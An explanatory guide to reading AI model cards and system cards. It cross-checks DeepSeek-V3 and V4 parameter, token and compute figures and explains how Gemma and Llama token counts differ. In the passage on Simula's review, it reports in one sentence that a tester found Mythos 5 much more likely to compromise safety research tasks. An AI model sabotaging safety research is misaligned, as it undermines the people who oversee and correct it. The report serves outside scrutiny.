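# How to read frontier model cards: training tokens, architecture and post-training claims

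## What model cards are and the terms they use

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its design, training, evaluation and limits. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, now also publish longer documents, such as system cards and technical reports. These are the main public source on how frontier models were made, and some are far more detailed than others.

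Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its model V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads. A smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion at a time and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also gives the number of layers, the learning rates and two fixes it applied when training became unstable. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

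GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, which customers can use only through OpenAI and its cloud partners. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence: OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them through its own processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information. The card then spends a paragraph on how the company trains its reasoning models in general before turning to safety. The part on data and training gives no parameter or token count.

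This gap exists partly because companies differ in what they are willing to reveal, and partly because the documents have different origins and purposes.

### Where model cards came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so most writers date it to 2019. People who wanted to use a trained model had no standard way to find out how well it worked, or for whom. The team's leading example was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, which the companies' documentation had not warned about.

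Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important section was the results, which they wanted developers to break down by group because a good average can hide poor performance for one group. Their sample card for a smile detector shows that when the detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second sample card covered a tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better, so Mitchell and colleagues argued that each new version needs a new card.

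"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for much less about training. It says the training data section "may not be possible to provide in practice", in which case the developer should at least describe how groups are distributed in the data. It also doesn't ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Its own toxicity card lists the training data as proprietary and adds a line on where the comments came from. The original format therefore allowed for a thin training section.

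Mitchell and colleagues also recognized that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They did not expect standards to prevent misleading cards any time soon, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

Developers adopted the format unevenly. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues that found evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories in over 90% of a sample of 100 model cards, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

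### From model cards to system cards

The term "system card" came into common use at Meta in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document summarizing a system's components and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot covering how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. The reasoning was that a product usually combines several models with other software. An image classifier might help remove banned content in one product and order a feed in another, and a card for the classifier alone wouldn't explain either product.

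OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for documents about whether a system was safe enough to release. "System" still meant a model plus the filters and rules around it. OpenAI wrote one card for its image generator DALL·E 2 and another to go with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which cites both the Mitchell paper and Meta's post. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) credits model cards and system cards as its inspiration. According to Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026), OpenAI used the GPT-4 card to report on false statements, harmful content and cybersecurity risk, and on testing by more than fifty outside experts.

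Anthropic's documents follow the same pattern. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) and model welfare (whether the model itself could be harmed). The subsection on training data and process takes up about a page of the introduction. *AI Transparency Atlas* compared recent documents from five developers and judged OpenAI's safety evaluations for GPT-5 the most extensive and Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 the most detailed. These two companies therefore publish plenty on safety and little on how the model works, which is nearly the reverse of the usual weakness of model cards.

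Google has kept the older name, "model card". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* indexes what the company calls "simple, structured overviews", most with the date of their last update. Samadi points out that these cards also contain a good deal about safety testing, so a document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it covers.

### Where the facts sit, and who checks them

Information about one model is usually spread over several places. OpenAI's launch post for Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, has benchmark scores, customer quotes and prices. A page in OpenAI's developer documentation, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window (the most text the model can handle at once) of 1,050,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by the EU AI Act, states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier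 model. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI said the training run was its largest yet and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. The system card's section on data and training includes none of this information.

| Document | Who writes it | What it mostly holds | Who outside can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
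| Model card | The developer | A short account of design, data, tests and limits | Nobody as a matter of course |
| System card | The developer, with some results from outside testers | Safety and capability evaluations | The testers, for the parts they ran |
| Technical report | The developer's researchers | Architecture, training recipe, benchmark scores | Anyone, for claims about weights that are public |
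| Launch post | The developer | Scores, customer quotes, prices | Benchmark owners who run the model themselves |
| Developer documentation | The developer | Input and output limits, knowledge date | Customers, who soon run into the limits |
| Weights and configuration file | The developer | The parameters, and the settings needed to run them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Legal filing | The developer's legal entity | Types and amounts of training data, under set headings | The regulator |

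The developer is the author in every row. Samadi writes that system cards also "remain controlled by the organisations whose systems they describe".

Weights are the best evidence because they are the model itself rather than a description of it. They come with a configuration file, a small text file that lists details such as the number of layers and experts. Anyone can count the parameters and check the total against the report. The files don't record how much text the developer used, so an outsider can confirm DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters but has to take its 33 trillion tokens largely on trust.

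For closed models, outside checks come from testers the developer lets in. OpenAI, for instance, ran some of Astra's security tests with the firm Gray Swan. Reviewers can also read the document critically, as the Norwegian research institute Simula did in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Cards from OpenAI and Google had similar problems. The review also shows the limits of letting testers in. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than earlier versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic printed the result, but Simula's reviewers objected that it appeared under a reassuring headline.

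Cards also change after release. The Astra card's change log had six entries by 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after publication, including one that corrected health benchmark scores. Anyone who cites a card should note the date of the version they read.

### Terms for size

Before a language model can process text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, "unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 different tokens. Developers count several things in tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are the amount of training text, Astra's 1,050,000 are the most the model can handle at once, and OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that a customer sends in.

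A parameter, or weight, is a number that training adjusts. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and fitting the line to points on a graph means finding good values for both. Training a language model is the same kind of task with billions of parameters.

In a dense model, every token passes through all the main parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers made up of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. In V4-Pro, each MoE layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Each token goes through six of the routed experts and the shared one.

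This is why DeepSeek gives two sizes for each model. A computer has to store the total parameters (1.6 trillion for V4-Pro), but each token uses only the active parameters (49 billion). The number of active parameters and the number of training tokens largely determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training, or FLOP. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need roughly as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro, but about a thirtieth of the storage. If an article gives only one size for an MoE model, it could be either figure.

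### Terms for training

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. After "The capital of France is", it should give a high probability to "Paris". If it doesn't, the training software adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

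Mid-training has no settled definition. Developers mostly use the word for a later stage of training that continues the same prediction task on more carefully chosen data, such as long documents or code. DeepSeek mentions adding "agentic data" in a mid-training phase, presumably records of models using tools to complete tasks. It gives no separate token count there, so the size of that phase is unclear.

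Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. For example, a prompt might contain a long letter and a request to summarise it, and the answer would be a good summary. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the model might write sixteen solutions to a maths problem, and a program would reward those that end in the right answer. Many models trained this way write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

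Distillation means training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths and coding, each with SFT and then RL, and used them as teachers for the single model it released.

All these terms name methods, but not how much each was used. "We used reinforcement learning" is true of nearly every current frontier model. The claim becomes informative once the developer adds which tasks it used and how it scored them.

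### Four labels for a figure

Articles repeat numbers about AI models from other articles, and a developer's own figure can end up beside someone's guess with nothing to show which is which. Four labels help readers tell them apart.

A figure is stated if the developer gives it, as DeepSeek does with the 33 trillion tokens. The label refers only to the figure's source, so a stated figure can still be wrong.

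A figure is derived if someone calculates it from stated figures. For example, V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, which works out to about 3%. Simple arithmetic can also show whether stated figures agree with each other. OpenAI's documentation gives Astra a maximum of 922,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens, which add up to its context window of 1,050,000 tokens.

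A figure is estimated if it rests on outside evidence and assumptions. OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4, so others tried to work it out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) gives one calculation of about 17 trillion parameters, based on how GPT-4's performance grew with scale. If GPT-4 was instead a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that followed the pattern of an earlier Google model, the estimate falls to around 1.1 trillion. Changing one assumption changes the result fifteenfold, so an estimate is of little use unless its assumptions are stated.

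The remaining details are undisclosed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The term does not mean "none", so a developer that does not mention synthetic data (text that a model generated or rewrote) may still have used a great deal of it.

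## DeepSeek-V4: checking tokens, parameters and compute against one another

DeepSeek published enough about V4 that readers can check some of its figures against each other. The parameter counts should match the number and size of the experts. The active parameters and training tokens together give a rough estimate of training compute. If a developer also states how many hours its chips ran, readers can calculate how fast each chip must have been and check whether that speed is realistic. DeepSeek gave all of these figures for its earlier model V3, and most of them for V4.

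### Where V4 stands now

V4 is no longer DeepSeek's newest model. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, the finished V4-Pro on 13 August and V4.1-Flash on 10 September. In late November, the latest language model on DeepSeek's release list (DeepSeek, 2026) was still the 17 October update to V4.1-Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that three V5 model names had appeared in DeepSeek's public code, but this does not show that V5 has been released.

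DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September its own service would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro came out. A customer who asked for "deepseek-v4-pro" in October therefore got answers from a different model with about a third as many parameters. Other companies can still run the original, because DeepSeek released the V4 weights under the permissive MIT licence. V4-Pro is still the largest model whose design DeepSeek has published.

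### How a token reaches its experts

V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each token passes through them in order. Inside the model a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, which every layer revises. A layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the expert part then works on each token separately:

1. The router holds a set of learned numbers for each of the 384 routed experts. It multiplies the token's numbers by each set and adds up the results, which gives one raw score per expert.
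2. A formula makes every score positive. V4 uses the square root of ln(1 + eˣ), so a raw score of 2 becomes about 1.46 and a raw score of −2 becomes about 0.36.
3. The router adds a small correction to each expert's score and picks the six highest.
4. The six chosen experts process the token, and the layer mixes their outputs in proportion to their uncorrected scores. If those scores were 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the first expert would supply 30% of the mix and the last one 6%.
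5. The shared expert processes the token whatever the scores were, and the layer adds its output to the mix.

Step 3 includes the correction because the experts are on different chips. If most tokens went to a few experts, some chips would be overloaded while others sat idle. During training, the software lowers the correction for busy experts and raises it for underused ones, by 0.001 at a time. DeepSeek used the same method in V3.

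In its first three layers, V4-Pro assigns experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity instead of by scoring, so the same token always goes to the same experts.

The word "expert" can mislead. The router and the 384 experts in each layer develop a division of labour during training without anyone assigning them subjects, and it may not match any subject a person would recognise. *DeepSeek-V4* also uses "experts" for the more than ten separate models, for maths, coding and other areas, that served as teachers in post-training.

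### Counting the parameters

Each expert in V4-Pro consists of three parameter matrices, each 7,168 by 3,072 according to the configuration file. One expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, or about 66 million.

The other large parts are the attention matrices and the two tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. The file and the technical report give their dimensions too. The four largest attention matrices together have about 296 million parameters per layer.

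| Part of V4-Pro | Calculation | Total parameters | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 61 layers × 384 experts (6 active) × 66 million | 1,547 billion | 24.2 billion |
| Shared experts | 61 layers × 1 expert × 66 million | 4.0 billion | 4.0 billion |
| Attention, four largest grids | 61 layers × 296 million | 18.1 billion | 18.1 billion |
| Token tables | 2 × 128,000 tokens × 7,168 | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
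| Sum | | 1,571 billion | 48.1 billion |
| DeepSeek's figure | | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

Both sums agree with DeepSeek's figures. The table omits small parts such as the routers, which account for most of the gap in the active parameter count. The experts hold almost 99% of the parameters but account for only just over half of the computation per token, because attention runs in full for every token.

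The same method works for V4-Flash. It has 43 layers with 257 experts each, and each expert has about 25 million parameters, for a total of 278 billion. Attention and the token tables bring the total to about 284 billion, the figure in the report. The model card for *DeepSeek-V4* lists 285 billion. The difference is too small to matter, but it shows that two official documents on one model can disagree. The card's cover also has an "updated" date three days before its publication date.

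Larger differences come from what a developer decides to include. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the V4-Flash update of 31 July at 284 billion parameters, or 304 billion with an optional module for speculative decoding. Such a module speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead for the main model to check together. The module in V4.1-Flash has three layers. Three extra layers of V4-Flash's size would hold about 19 billion parameters in their experts, which is close to the 20 billion gap.

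A module like that may also explain an increase in V4-Pro's listed parameter count. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware and its performance, the card for the August version lists 1.7 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion for the April preview. SemiAnalysis gives no reason for the increase. Three more layers the size of V4-Pro's existing ones would add about 76 billion parameters and bring the total to roughly 1.65 trillion. This is a guess, but someone with the August weights could check it.

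*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 552 billion "backbone" parameters for the model, 545 billion of them in its 40 layers of 385 experts. The model also has 196 billion parameters in Engram, a set of lookup tables for runs of two, three or four tokens. Engram takes up a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic, because the model reads only a few entries for each token. DeepSeek's launch announcement mentions only the 552 billion, but the model stores 748 billion parameters in total.

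V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer. Most prompt tokens can skip the second half of the layers because the model doesn't have to predict anything at those positions.

DeepSeek writes that the base version of V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro's in several areas with "only 1/3 total parameters and 1/4 activated parameters". The 1/3 figure is right for the backbone alone, but including Engram raises it to nearly half. The 1/4 figure matches neither of V4.1-Flash's active parameter counts, since 16 billion is about a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion and 8 billion is about a sixth. A quarter would be about 12 billion, the midpoint of the two counts.

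### From parameters and tokens to compute

A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The training software then works backwards through the layers, calculating how the error depends on each parameter and on each layer's input. Because there are two sets of calculations, this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

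The derived training compute is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion) and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Flash (6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion).

The formula uses the active parameter count because experts that the router doesn't select do no arithmetic. Using V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters instead would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times too high.

The formula leaves out several kinds of computation, including the part of attention that compares tokens with each other. This part uses no parameters, and it grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, so an average token had about 2,000 others before it. Comparing it with all of them takes about 10 billion operations, on top of the 74 billion that involve the parameters when the model makes a prediction. These comparisons therefore add about 14% to the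 formula's estimate for V3.

A reader can't make the same correction for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek's description of the training set-up doesn't break down the 33 trillion tokens by sequence length. DeepSeek started training the model on sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and a million. V4's attention reduces the compute needed by reading a compressed version of the earlier text and, in about half of the layers, only selected pieces of it.

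A compute estimate based on parameters and tokens also leaves out repeated work. V4's training had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. After a spike, the software went back to an earlier saved state and trained for a while with a method that DeepSeek calls Anticipatory Routing, in which a slightly older copy of the model chooses the experts. Training was about 20% slower while this method was on. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as negligible because the method ran only after spikes, but it doesn't say how many spikes there were.

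Post-training also takes compute, both for the teacher models and for the final model that learned from them. DeepSeek's account of the process doesn't include a figure for this compute.

These omissions could matter legally. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives the developer extra duties. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 3% below that threshold. For V3, attention alone added more than 3%, so a full count could easily put V4-Pro over the threshold.

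### DeepSeek-V3: the full check

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its technical report lists 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China to comply with US export rules.

V3's stated sizes match its weights. The model has 58 layers with experts, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert. At 44 million parameters per expert, the experts hold about 656 billion parameters, and the rest of the model holds another 15 billion, for a total of about 671 billion. For each token, the model runs eight routed experts and the shared one in each of these layers, so about 37 billion parameters are active.

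The rest of the check takes three lines:

- Compute: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Chip time: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.6 billion seconds
- Speed: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 340 trillion operations per second per chip

An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of V3's heavy arithmetic. The implied speed is around 35% of the 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit maximum. Chips in large training runs fall short of their maximum because they spend a good deal of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Well-run projects often reach 30 to 50% of the 16-bit maximum, so V3's figures are plausible.

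The check would have caught a big exaggeration. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the GPU hours for the same training, each chip would have needed to perform 3,400 trillion operations per second, which no H800 can. The check is much less likely to catch smaller errors. If DeepSeek had claimed twice the hours, the speed would be 170 trillion operations per second, which is slow but possible. And if the true token count and the true hours were both double what DeepSeek reported, the implied speed wouldn't change.

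DeepSeek also reported that V3 needed 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 hours, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a typical rate instead of taking it from a log of all chip activity. This may make little difference for V3, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll training back to an earlier state. For a run with many interruptions, the two methods could give quite different totals.

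### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its training cost, which DeepSeek put at $5.576 million. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour for 2.788 million hours, including 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by training V3 further. R1 drew worldwide attention, and many commentators took the $5.6 million as the cost of creating it, or even as DeepSeek's whole budget. They compared that figure with the billions that American companies were spending on chips and data centres. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

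DeepSeek had not made that claim. Its V3 report said the sum covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. That earlier work can cost far more than the final run, because a developer may try hundreds of ideas at a smaller scale before settling on a design. The sum also excluded salaries, and it predated R1.

The $2 was also an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, on which the pretraining would have taken about 54 days. If each chip cost $30,000, a round number for illustration, buying them would have cost about $61 million, before buildings, networks or electricity.

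A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was still cheaper, perhaps several times cheaper, but the gap was far smaller than the one between $5.6 million and billions. The speed check also supports $5.6 million as a reasonable price for 2.8 million hours of chip time.

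### V4 without the GPU hours

DeepSeek was less open about V4. The pretraining sections of *DeepSeek-V4* don't give the GPU hours, the cost or the name of the chip. DeepSeek says it tested one piece of software, which helps chips exchange data about experts, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It presents this as a speed test for running models, though some readers may take it as a hint about the training cluster. The model card has no compute figures either, and no token count.

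The last step of the check is therefore impossible for V4, and a reader can only assume a speed and calculate the hours from it. At V3's speed, V4-Pro would have needed about 7.9 million GPU hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. Chips twice as fast would halve the hours, though newer chips would probably cost more to rent. This estimate can't be used to check the figure of 33 trillion tokens, because it assumes that figure is right.

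| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (derived) | Pretraining GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.664 million (stated) |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million (estimated at V3's speed) |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million (estimated at V3's speed) |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 million (estimated at V3's speed) |

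V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, despite training on twice as many tokens, because it uses about a third as many parameters per token. DeepSeek found that the V4-Flash base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on most benchmarks, so training compute is a poor guide to quality across generations.

The row for V4.1-Flash depends on which count of active parameters is used. Using 8 billion would halve the compute. The higher count is the better choice because the model has to predict the next token throughout a text during training, and each prediction requires both halves of the layers. The result is still approximate, since about an eighth of the training tokens came from material that combined images and text, and a separate part of the model processes the images.

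### What the weights can and cannot prove

Counting the parameters in V4-Pro's weights is a reliable test, because software that runs the model needs the correct size of every grid.

File size is a less reliable guide to parameter count. Many models store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so people often divide the size of a download in bytes by two to get the count. V4's routed experts use only four bits per parameter, so the 1.55 trillion parameters in V4-Pro's routed experts take up about 775 gigabytes. Dividing that by two would suggest fewer than 400 billion parameters.

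The active parameter count is slightly weaker evidence than the total, because the number of experts per token is a setting in the configuration file. A user could change it from six to four or eight and the model would still run, though probably worse. A tester could confirm that six works best, which would be good evidence that DeepSeek trained the model with six.

The token count can't be tested this way, because training changes the values of the parameters but not their number. Other figures in the report are consistent with 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek updated the parameters after every 94.4 million tokens for most of the run, which implies about 350,000 updates, a plausible number. But all of these figures come from DeepSeek, and only its training logs could confirm them.

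DeepSeek also doesn't say how much of each kind of data it used, and an outsider can't work out the amounts from the weights. In the technical report, it lists web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers, and describes removing text that looked automatically generated. In the model card, it divides the pretraining data into public material from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. It adds that a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs used later in training may draw on user input, after steps to remove identifying information.

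## Gemma and Llama: what a token count does and does not measure

Even if DeepSeek's figure of 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro is exact, it doesn't measure how much material the model had to learn from, because the amount of text in a token varies and developers differ on what they include in the count. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, two families of open-weight models, are useful for working out what a count means. For several generations, both companies published a token count with each release.

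### The published counts

Google's figures in the table come from *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The Llama 4 figures come from Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), a model card that covers both Llama 4 models, and the older Llama figures come from Meta's documents on those models. The ratios are calculated by dividing tokens by parameters, or by active parameters for the Llama 4 models, which are MoE.

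| Generation | Smallest model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Largest model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 7B | 1 trillion | 150 | 65B | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7B | 2 trillion | 290 | 70B | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024) | 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Scout | 40 trillion | 2,350 | Maverick | 22 trillion | 1,290 |
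| Gemma 1 (2024) | 2B | 3 trillion | 1,200 | 7B | 6 trillion | 700 |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2B | 2 trillion | 760 | 27B | 13 trillion | 480 |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 27B | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | E2B | undisclosed | – | 31B | undisclosed | – |

The training data for Meta's largest model grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15.6 trillion in about a year and a half. The training data for Google's 27B model grew only from 13 trillion tokens to 14 trillion between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Google attributed the increase to mixing in images.

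Even official documents can get these comparisons wrong. *Gemma 2* states in a caption that the 27B model was trained on "2/3rds less data" than Llama 3 70B, which would be 5 trillion tokens compared with Llama 3's 15 trillion. The 27B model was actually trained on 13 trillion tokens, which is 13% less.

### Gemma 4 and Muse Spark

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives no token count for any of its five models. It describes "a similar pre-training as Gemma 3" and lists web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff of January 2025. Google DeepMind's model card has no count either. Using Gemma 3's 14 trillion tokens as the figure for Gemma 4 would be only a weak estimate.

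The Gemma 4 report gives the number of chips used for training, such as 10,240 of Google's TPU v6e chips for the 31B model. Readers can't estimate the token count from this without knowing how long the run lasted, since sixty days on those chips would process twice as many tokens as thirty.

Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta's two long documents on the model, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, are mostly about risks and test results. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), an EU form, requires only a size range for each type of data.

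According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it could now train a model to match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Maverick's stated figures imply about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so by Meta's claim an equally capable model would now need less than about 2.2 × 10²³. The claim doesn't show how much compute Meta used to train Muse Spark, which is a stronger model than Maverick, or whether the saving came from fewer tokens, fewer active parameters or both.

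### How much text is in a token

Developers usually build a tokenizer by running a program over a sample of text. The program starts with single bytes, finds the two that most often occur side by side, and merges them into a new token. Then it looks for the next most common pair, which may include tokens it has already made. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are mostly single tokens, and rare words take several.

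Llama 2 reused Llama 1's tokenizer, which has 32,000 entries. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found that for Llama 3, Meta took the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 more. With more merges, each token covers more text. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta measured an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, up from 3.17 with the old tokenizer.

For a novel of 500,000 characters, this gives:

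- Llama 2's tokenizer: 500,000 ÷ 3.17 ≈ 158,000 tokens
- Llama 3's tokenizer: 500,000 ÷ 3.94 ≈ 127,000 tokens

The same novel takes a fifth fewer tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer than with Llama 2's. If Meta's sample is representative of all the training text, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have been about 18.6 trillion with Llama 2's tokenizer. On that assumption, the training text grew about ninefold in characters from Llama 2 to Llama 3, though only 7.5-fold in tokens.

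The gap can be larger in other languages, because a tokenizer built mostly on English splits their text into smaller pieces. Google changed tokenizers for Gemma 3 and describes the new one as more balanced for languages other than English, so Gemma 2's 13 trillion tokens and Gemma 3's 14 trillion are also in slightly different units. Byte counts would be a fairer measure, but developers rarely publish them.

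A tokenizer also gives some evidence about the data, since the order of its merges depends on which pairs were common in the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* used this to estimate the mix of text behind Llama 1's tokenizer. The estimate agreed with Meta's list of languages, but its share of books was far above the 4.5% that Meta reported for the model's training data. Meta probably built the tokenizer on different text, so this method can't replace a developer's own account of its data.

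### Images, sound and extra training stages

The number of tokens in an image or a sound clip depends on how the model encodes it. Gemma 3 turns every picture into 256 tokens, so a trillion tokens would cover about 4 billion pictures. Gemma 4 lets the user choose a limit between 70 and 1,120 tokens per picture. If a developer had the same choice in training, the same pictures could add sixteen times as many tokens to the total at the highest limit as at the lowest.

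The 12B version of Gemma 4 turns every 40 milliseconds of audio into one token, so an hour of speech comes to 90,000 tokens. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, or perhaps 12,000 tokens of text. The recording would therefore count as about seven times as many tokens as its transcript. It holds some information that the transcript lacks, such as tone of voice, but it doesn't contain seven times as many facts.

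Meta describes Llama 4's tokens as "multimodal data" without a breakdown. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on disclosure, gave Meta the point for data size, although the criterion calls for a figure for each type of data. The report gave no points for the mix of languages, the mix of subjects or the sources of synthetic data, because Meta had not disclosed them.

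Developers also differ on where pretraining ends. Google trained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then lengthened them to 128,000 "at the end of pre-training" for all but the smallest model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) puts the same kind of work in a separate "mid-training" stage, along with other new training recipes. The Llama 4 card gives a token count for pretraining, but it's unclear whether that includes mid-training. Google also used a larger share of high-quality data towards the end of Gemma 1's training. Another company might have given that part its own name and left its tokens out of the pretraining count.

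### Repeated and rewritten text

A token count normally means tokens processed in training, so a page used three times counts three times. Meta trained its largest Llama 1 model on 1.4 trillion tokens, of which 4.5%, or 63 billion, came from Wikipedia. The model went through Wikipedia about two and a half times, so the text without repeats was only about 26 billion tokens long.

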